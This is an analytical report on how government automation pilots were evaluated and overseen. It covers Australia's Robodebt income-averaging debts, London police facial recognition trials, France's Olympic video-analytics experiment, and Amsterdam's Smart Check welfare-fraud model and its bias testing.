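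### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Human Services, and the tax office held the total each employer had paid them over the year. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Richard Glenn (2017), then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, described the older way of comparing the two. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They asked the recipient for payslips and could compel employers to hand over payroll records. They could average a person's annual income only after every other way of finding the real figures had failed.

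Robodebt made averaging routine:

1. A computer compared the employer's total with the recipient's reported earnings.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the total without entering fortnightly earnings, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment. Employers often gave that period as the whole financial year.
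4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. It added up the overpayments and often charged a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. Her job ends, and from January to June she truthfully reports no income and receives $550 a fortnight in benefits. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her $26,000 that financial year. In this simplified example, a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar.

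| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

She owes nothing, but confirming the correct annual total of $26,000 would trigger the debt. To avoid it, she would have to enter her earnings for each fortnight, perhaps five years later.

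Glenn investigated a very similar complaint. Ms H left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The system charged her $5,874.53. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. A debt collector was already demanding the full amount. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

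Glenn noted that averaging could also produce a debt that was too small. It worked tolerably for people with steady earnings, but many recipients had irregular earnings. An expert witness to the commission, writing for Austaxpolicy, singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

People faced a heavy burden of proof. The commission noted in its overview (reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, barnoldlaw, 2023) that the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

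### From 2,600 people to 20,000 letters a week

In 2014, before it ran any pilot, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually. Just over 95% differed, according to an official summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not measure the size of the errors, but most of them overstated the debt, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*.

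A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The government planned 866,857 reviews and expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums are in Australian dollars). By the commission's dates, the pilot ran in May and June, after the government had counted these savings. Glenn's report instead places the pilot before the approval.

| Stage | Began | Scale | What officials had found out | What they had not established |
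|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pilot | May 2015 | 1,000 people, then 1,600 | Response rate, share of reviews producing a debt, average debt, appeals | Whether the debts were lawful or correct |
| Manual programme | July 2015 | 100,000 discrepancies | Little, since nobody properly evaluated it | The same, for a group nearly 40 times as large |
| Limited online release | July 2016 | About 1,000 people | That the software had faults | Whether recipients could understand the screens |
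| Full online release | September 2016 | 20,000 letters a week | By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts | How many debts were too high, and by how much |

Almost 70% of the pilot's reviews produced a debt, and the average debt was $2,546. These results looked encouraging, but false debts improved both figures just as much as real ones, so the fault made the pilot look more successful.

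Only about 40% of the people in the pilot contacted the department, far fewer than the budget had assumed. Everyone else was liable to have their income averaged, so officials were going to use a method they called a "last resort" in most cases. The appeal rate was only about 2%, but people who had not seen a letter could hardly appeal. By the pilot's final report, reviewers had finished eight appeals and changed the decision in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight appeals are too few to give an error rate. Still, nobody checked a random sample of debts against payslips, although these results were a good reason to do so.

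Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, it would not be sent to her. The commission thought she had either been told the results orally or not been told them because her staff feared giving her bad news.

The manual programme started on 1 July, eight weeks before the pilot's final report. The online version followed in 2016, but the department put off testing its screens with users until 2017. From September 2016, the department sent as many letters each week as it had investigated cases in a year under the old process.

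Earlier results were also a poor guide to this stage. People who responded to the manual programme had spoken to an officer who could hear their explanation and enter the right figures. Glenn pointed out that the manual cases had generally been higher-risk, so the later cases probably included more people who owed nothing. He asked Human Services whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and it had not.

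### What officials did with the warnings

Officials received warnings throughout the scheme's life, starting before Cabinet approved it.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Social Services' lawyers doubted that averaged debts complied with the law | Human Services continued to develop the scheme |
| January 2015 | Social Services told Human Services that the law would have to change | A Human Services manager took averaging out of the draft brief |
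| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers that staff could not investigate discrepancies properly | The department launched the online version |
| December 2016 | The press and the Australian Council of Social Service reported false debts | Ministers defended averaging, while the department improved its letters and website |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped |
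| April 2017 | The Ombudsman criticised the planning and warned of over-recovery | The department accepted all eight recommendations and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and never had the draft finished |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt in a Federal Court case | Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
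| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it eight weeks later |

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, also objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

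In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief which mentioned that the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was needed and that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed its development.

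Complaints gave little indication of the scale of the problem. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about online debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one complaint for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by late January, though the periods do not match exactly.

During its investigation, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal advice on averaging. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and supplied a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. After further questions, the department handed over both documents and falsely explained that Human Services had changed the scheme between the two. Glenn then reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (Human Services). If the only information is an annual total, a correct calculation can still produce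 a debt for someone who owes nothing. Ministers nevertheless cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The Ombudsman's office drafted a section on legality for its follow-up report in 2019. Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, objected to the section and told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain". He removed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

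Human Services could easily contain tribunal rulings because the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did not publish its decisions. The department could correct the debt of the person who had appealed and go on averaging everyone else's income. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, it similarly recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. But Deanna Amato filed another claim in June. The Solicitor-General's advice left the government with no arguable defence, and it settled, accepting a court declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

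### How many people the delay affected

Robodebt's refunds can be used to estimate roughly how many people the scheme harmed per week, the figure that the earlier formula multiplies by the number of weeks until a halt. The government repaid about 381,000 people from whom it had collected debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The announcement in November 2019 came 229 weeks after the manual programme started, so the average was about 1,660 people a week.

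| If averaging had stopped at | Weeks saved | People spared, at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the manual programme, July 2015 | 229 | 381,000 |
| The start of 2017, when press criticism peaked | 150 | 250,000 |
| The Clayton Utz draft, August 2018 | 66 | 110,000 |
| The Solicitor-General's advice, September 2019 | 8 | 13,000 |

The real pace varied, and the department suspended averaging in some reviews for several months in 2017, so the lower rows are only approximate. Some of the people who received refunds had probably been overpaid, and the department could have established the amount from payslips. But the estimate also leaves out people who faced a demand and never paid any of it.

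The first legal warning came about seven months before the manual programme began, so the government spent all 229 weeks deciding to stop, not detecting the legal fault. If it had capped the programme at the pilot's 2,600 people until it had checked the law and a sample of debts, the number affected would have stayed below 1% of the number who later received refunds.

### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

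The commission put the refunds at $746 million and the debts the government wrote off at $1.751 billion. Other accounts of the refunds range from "more than A$720m" in RNZ (2025) to $751 million in The Conversation. Three debt collection firms earned $11.6 million pursuing nearly 300,000 of the debts and recovered little more than ten cents in the dollar, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023).

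Recipients began a class action on the day the government announced the end of averaging, and the case settled a year later. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that group members received about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reported that administration and legal costs could bring the new deal to $548.5 million. Late registration for a share closed in May 2026. The refunds and the two rounds of compensation come to about $1.33 billion, and the scheme never delivered all the savings it promised.

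The scheme's harm went beyond money. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the commission. The commission also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter, and it was confident that there had been others.

The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager who had changed the draft brief, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report also found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors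 because it lacked enough admissible evidence and because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

### A failed pilot or a known fault?

Glenn's 2017 report treats Robodebt's problems largely as failures of planning that more user testing and a slower expansion could have reduced. Some of the commission's findings fit that account. Two of the officials who designed the scheme were not lawyers and said the department had always used averaging. The commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the new use of averaging was unlawful, and could not conclude that they had meant to mislead Cabinet.

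But the two checks missing from the pilot had already taken place. Human Services had its 95% result on accuracy, and Social Services had its legal advice. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against the scheme, described what followed as a breakdown of every check, including "gaming" of tribunal and court review. Carney was a party to the dispute, but the later findings against Withnell and Wilson support much of his description. The royal commission also found that Campbell had stopped staff from answering a request for legal advice in January 2017 and had decided later that year not to take delivery of a critical consultants' report.

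The evidence favours evasion over ignorance, at least from January 2015. But knowledge was split between departments, with lawyers in one understanding the legal problem and analysts in another holding the accuracy figures, while most of the Cabinet had neither. A better pilot might have helped if an independent evaluator had been required to publish both the legal problem and the accuracy figures. A more thorough report to the same managers would probably have gone no further than the brief that never reached Campbell.

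Supporters of shielding can reasonably point out that fear silenced many of these officials, which fits the candour prediction. The commission described intense pressure to deliver savings and a culture that discouraged bad news. Protection for staff who reported faults, like that given to pilots, might have encouraged more of them to speak. But it would not have made managers listen to Taylor, who raised concerns for a year without such protection and finally wrote to Campbell directly. Relief from legal review would not have eased the pressure from ministers and a budget target either. The Federal Court succeeded where the tribunal had failed because its ruling would be public and would apply far beyond one claimant. Human Services could not avoid such a ruling by cancelling Masterton's debt, because someone else could still sue.

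## Police camera trials in London and at the Paris Olympics

Two police camera trials had outside evaluators who published unflattering results, whereas Robodebt had no independent evaluator to publish what its officials knew. In London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) used live facial recognition to search passing crowds for wanted people. At the Paris Olympics, police and transport companies tested software designed to detect events, such as someone leaving a bag behind, without identifying anyone.

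### How matching against a watchlist works

The Met ran ten test deployments between August 2016 and February 2019, starting at the Notting Hill Carnival. It later set up cameras at a Remembrance Sunday ceremony, the port of Hull, a shopping centre in Stratford, and the streets of Soho and Romford. According to the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), software found each face in the video, turned it into a digital signature and compared that with the signatures of people on a watchlist. If two were similar enough, officers in a control room saw both pictures side by side and decided whether to have the person stopped. The system checked everyone who walked past, whereas US immigration officers use an app to scan people they have already singled out.

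The threshold is the similarity score at which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them. In the following invented example, 30,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Listed people spotted | False alerts | Alerts that are correct | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
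| Low | 9 | 300 | 3% | 1 in 100 |
| Medium | 7 | 30 | 19% | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 83% | 1 in 30,000 |

At the medium threshold, the software raises no alert for 99.9% of the people who are not on the list. But 81% of its alerts are wrong, because wanted people are so rare in a crowd that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than true ones.

### What the independent researchers saw

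Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, watched the last six deployments from the control rooms and the street. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse.

- Officers rejected 16 as not credible.
- They tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd.
- Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right.

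Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, proved correct. Press reports gave the error rate as 81%, which slightly overstates the evidence because nobody checked the four people who disappeared or the 16 whom officers let pass. Even if all four who disappeared had been on the watchlist, only 29% of the matches would have been correct.

Officers were told at every briefing that a computer match did not prove identity, but in practice they tended to stop people the system flagged. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street team while still discussing whether the match was credible, and every time, the team tried to stop the person. At the last Romford deployment, street officers carried devices that showed the alerts. They often overruled the control room's decision not to stop someone, but never its decision to make a stop.

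Officers had to assemble the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The system flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list.

Fussey and Murray's main criticism of the method was that the Met mixed research with live policing. Avoiding the cameras was a way to decline to take part in the study, but officers treated it as suspicious, and some people who did it were arrested for minor offences. Avoiding them could also be hard. The warning signs were almost always outside camera range, but people who saw one had very little time to decide whether to turn away, and one detour took an extra 18 minutes.

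The Met's research plan covered the software's accuracy but did not explain how the trials would show whether facial recognition was useful to the police. Safer tests could have measured accuracy. Police in Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers, and American evaluators had measured performance in live conditions without sending officers after anyone. The Met tried a volunteer watchlist only in April 2019, after the ten deployments had ended, and its evaluators found that it offered limited lessons for policing. Tests on volunteers can't show how officers behave when an alert might lead to an arrest, but they could have established the basic error rates before the Met stopped members of the public.

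Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs in March 2019 that the police regarded a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". He thought a trial should instead produce evidence for deciding whether to go ahead at all.

### The Met's reply and the later laboratory tests

The Met declined to comment on a draft of the report, but after it was published a senior officer called it negative and unbalanced, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The force said its system made a mistake in only one case in 1,000, a figure it calculated by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of people who had passed the cameras instead of by the total number of alerts.

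Both figures can be right, as the medium threshold in the example shows. The rate per face is the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are correct, and so does anyone judging whether police should stop people based on an alert.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested newer software for the Met and South Wales Police and reported in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, the software spotted 89% of the people on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 on the list. The rate was lower with the shorter list because each passer-by was compared with fewer people.

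The laboratory found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but Black people set off more than others at lower thresholds. Raising the threshold reduces the number of innocent people stopped, but it also leaves fewer errors from which to judge whether they affect ethnic groups equally.

### Ed Bridges against South Wales Police

South Wales Police ran the other large British trial, starting in May 2017. Its Home Office grant required an independent evaluation, but the strongest check on the force came from Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. Bridges believed the cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade (Fussey and Murray, 2023). He sued with help from the civil liberties group Liberty and lost in the High Court in 2019.

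In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of five grounds:

- The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- Its data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scheme respected the right to privacy.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to promote equality required.

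The judges objected that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, partly because the manufacturer kept details of its training data secret. They had no clear evidence that the software was biased. They did not find the use of the cameras disproportionate or ban the technology. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and later resumed deployments.

Fussey and Murray had warned a year earlier that a court might well find the Met's trials unlawful for similar reasons. No statute explicitly authorised live facial recognition, so the Met relied mainly on its general common-law powers. It did not need to ask for an exemption because Parliament had written no specific rules for the technology.

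### Routine use in London by 2026

The Met began operational use in early 2020, about six months after Fussey and Murray's report and before the Bridges appeal. In 2025 its cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces and led to 1,010 arrests, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. That is about one arrest for every 3,500 faces.

The error rate has fallen sharply. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, no more than about 1% of all alerts were false. It would no longer be fair to judge the system's accuracy by the software of 2019.

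Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. That conclusion is hard to accept without knowing who passed the cameras. If half of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18. If 30% were Black, this would happen only about one time in 600. The software may not be the only cause, because false matches are more likely between people of the same ethnic group. A watchlist with many Black suspects would therefore expose more Black passers-by to errors.

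In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people away from knife crime, after a false match. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court, arguing that it still gave officers too much discretion. The Met won in the High Court in 2026. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that officers had by then made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology.

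The Met also piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, mounting them on lampposts and other structures instead of bringing them in vans. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the force's results as 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of use, and a 10.5% fall in local crime from the same period a year earlier. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

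The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The Met decided to keep the cameras despite much weaker evidence that they reduce crime. Crime in one town centre fell from the previous year, but that comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from a wider trend or from the effect of the extra officers who attend each deployment.

Other forces have followed. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all of them correct. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a false alert rate as high as one in 60,000 faces. It also doesn't show how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected.

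In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition, with a single body to oversee it. The following month, while still consulting on the law, the government promised to increase the number of camera vans available to police forces from ten to 50. The Met had by then been using facial recognition routinely for nearly six years.

### France's Olympic experiment

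French legislators set the rules before the trial began, in Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023, which allowed software to analyse images from security cameras in real time until 31 March 2025. Several cities had already bought such systems despite doubts about their legality. The law gave police and transport companies a legal basis to use them, but only to protect large sporting, recreational or cultural events from terrorism and other serious threats to people's safety.

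The software could look for only eight types of event, which the government listed by decree. The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal information. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, and each authorisation lasted a month at most. The law let prefects withdraw an authorisation once its conditions no longer held, but in 2023 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that they had to do so immediately.

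The law also required an evaluation, which the government assigned to a committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge. Its members included legislators from both houses, academics, a judge and a lawyer, but also representatives of the organisations using the system. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers about 800 cameras in some 70 places, at around 30 events. Most were in the Paris region, where the police, the metro operator RATP and the railway company SNCF all used software from the firm Wintics. Cannes, the only town to take part, used a rival product.

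The committee had little influence over the design. The government did not appoint most of its members until June 2024, after officials had chosen the suppliers and the technical requirements. The committee settled its evaluation plan on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony.

### Results by type of event

Performance varied greatly from one type of event to another.

| Event | Sample results | Committee's assessment and examples |
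|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics: 1,546 alerts, 21% false | Mostly satisfactory, with errors from shadows, reflections and moving branches |
| Dangerously dense crowd | RATP, Olympics: 346 alerts, 12% false | Mostly satisfactory, but weaker where cameras were too high or too close |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Mostly satisfactory |
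| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain, because operators set the software to raise very few alerts |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics: 193 alerts, 78% false | Very uneven, with alerts for benches, cleaning equipment and people sitting still |
| Weapon | Tested only in Cannes | Better after adjustment, but still many false alerts |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very poor, with alerts for car headlights and illuminated signs |
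| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it before live use | Very poor, with an alert in Cannes for a pavement |

Many technically correct alerts were useless. On the railways during the Olympics, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant. The metro's software raised 1,569 correct alerts of all types during the Olympics, but staff passed only 14 to the security control room.

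The first test in Cannes, at the film festival in May 2024, produced more alerts than staff could check. Seventeen cameras generated 37,194 alerts in 13 days. Staff checked 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer. Results improved at later events after the town chose better-placed cameras and raised the alert thresholds. Across all the events where Cannes used the system, one alert sent officers to investigate, and they found a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair.

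The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the system had very rarely led to an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. The Paris police reported one such case, when someone entered a closed area by the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF reported seven across the whole experiment, and the metro a few. One reason was that officers, soldiers and volunteers already filled the Olympic sites. The software was most useful in large areas with few patrols, if somebody was close enough to respond. The Games had justified the experiment politically, but they were a poor test of how useful the software would be on an ordinary day.

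### Did the safeguards get in the way of learning?

Some of the legal limits made learning harder, which supports the view that cautious rules can leave a trial too short and rigid for people to learn much from it. Operators could use the software only around qualifying events, so they often had just a few days to adjust it. Interior ministry staff had to supervise that work, which limited preparation for the first test in Cannes to four days. Suppliers could not collect the camera footage to train better versions. The metro operator found the process too centralised and wanted to deal with Wintics directly.

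The biggest gap in the evidence was that nobody could say what share of real intrusions or abandoned bags the software detected, because operators counted false alerts but rarely looked for events it had missed. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage, and suggested that staff leave out bags or walk into closed areas to see whether an alert followed. Only some operators made such checks, and only occasionally.

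At Vaires-sur-Marne the software detected two police patrols in the closed area, but nobody asked whether it had missed others until the committee insisted. The police then checked and found that there had been only those two. The check was easy, and no safeguard had prevented the police from doing it earlier. The Paris police also kept no statistics during the Olympics, explaining that officers were not yet familiar enough with the system.

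The committee found no breach of the law or of fundamental rights, and saw no sign that operators had targeted particular groups. But it warned that the abandoned-object alerts sometimes flagged people sitting beside their luggage, which could expose homeless people to extra attention if anyone misused the system. Deployments were also difficult to challenge in court in practice, a problem that France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, raised with the committee. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, later proposed that authorities publish authorisations a month in advance.

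### Three attempts to continue after the end date

The committee wrote that the experiment could not support any general conclusion about AI in video surveillance, and that whether to drop it, extend it or make it permanent was a political choice outside its remit. Both houses treated the lack of a conclusion as a reason to continue. A report for the Sénat, the upper house, said the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but that there were several arguments for an extension, including the users' unanimous support. A report for the Assemblée nationale said the experiment should be prolonged because any judgement was premature.

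The government had meanwhile tried to extend the experiment to 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill. The lower house approved the final text, *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the experiment was due to end. On 24 April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension, as the deputy Mickaël Bouloux recounts in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*. It did so on procedural grounds, not because of false alerts or privacy. French legislators may not add an amendment that has no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains in a later submission to the council.

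The experiment had already lapsed on 31 March, so the end date did stop it for a time. The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. As introduced, the bill revived the experiment until the end of 2027, more than two years before those Games. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* records that opponents tried to remove the renewal, arguing among other things that some towns were already using such software illegally. The Sénat, the upper house, adopted the final text, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), on 5 February 2026.

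A broader security law, RIPOST, followed that summer, and the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister behind the law, had run the Paris police during the Olympics and had sat on the evaluation committee as a representative of the system's users.

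### Could the evaluations change what came next?

Neither evaluation was binding. Fussey and Murray could observe and publish, but the Met had set no error rate at which it would stop and no date by which it had to decide. The Met may have chosen better software and stricter thresholds partly because of their criticism, but nothing obliged it to. The Court of Appeal, by contrast, could declare a police force's conduct unlawful, and South Wales Police had to change its rules in response. The case changed the conditions for using the cameras, but the police still decided whether to use them.

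The French committee had a firmer legal position but no more control over the outcome. The law required a report but did not specify what should follow from good or bad results. This created an awkward incentive, because the operators who measured the software also wanted to keep it. Their failure to count missed events helped make the results inconclusive, and legislators then used these results to argue for more time.

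The sunset clause had more effect than the evaluation. It made the government return to parliament, gave opponents a set time to object and ended the legal authority when the first extension failed. London's trials had no such clause, so the Met could move to routine use without a vote. But a majority can renew an expired power as easily as it first granted it, and the French government needed only a suitable bill to do so.

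A stronger clause could have renewed each type of event separately, and only if the software had met a standard for false alerts and missed events of that type. Intrusion detection might have passed. The committee raised the question of dropping fires and falls because the software was so poor at detecting them. A later bill in the Assemblée nationale still promoted real-time video analysis as a way to detect assaults and falls, although the experiment had never tested assault detection and the Paris police had abandoned fall detection before the Games began.

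## Supervised welfare pilots in Amsterdam and Norway

Amsterdam's welfare department had a system, Smart Check, that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The department measured which groups the system wrongly flagged and abandoned it when the results were bad, whereas the operators of the French camera software rarely checked what it had missed. In Norway, the welfare agency NAV took a model for predicting the length of sick leave to the national data protection authority, Datatilsynet, before using it. Neither project relied on an exemption, so they show how much officials can learn with the ordinary checks in place.

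### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for benefits and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may also delay the applicant's money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

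Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Amsterdam officials knew the risks from a national scandal. An algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Lighthouse examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and their joint account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

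Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows staff how much each characteristic raised or lowered a person's score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

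The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor sample of ordinary applicants. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

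### Bias in testing, and the correction

Amsterdam tested the model by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This showed which applicants the model's errors would have harmed.

The city had to decide which errors to compare. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on that choice.

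| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| All applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these four measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. If two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all four measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

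By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and women than men.

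The data scientists tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the model's association between traits common among non-Western applicants and cases worth investigating, even though nationality was not an input.

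The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and full-time parents with nothing to investigate became more disadvantaged relative to other applicants. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

### The recipients' council objects

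The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group of benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some inputs, including age, because of its criticism. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

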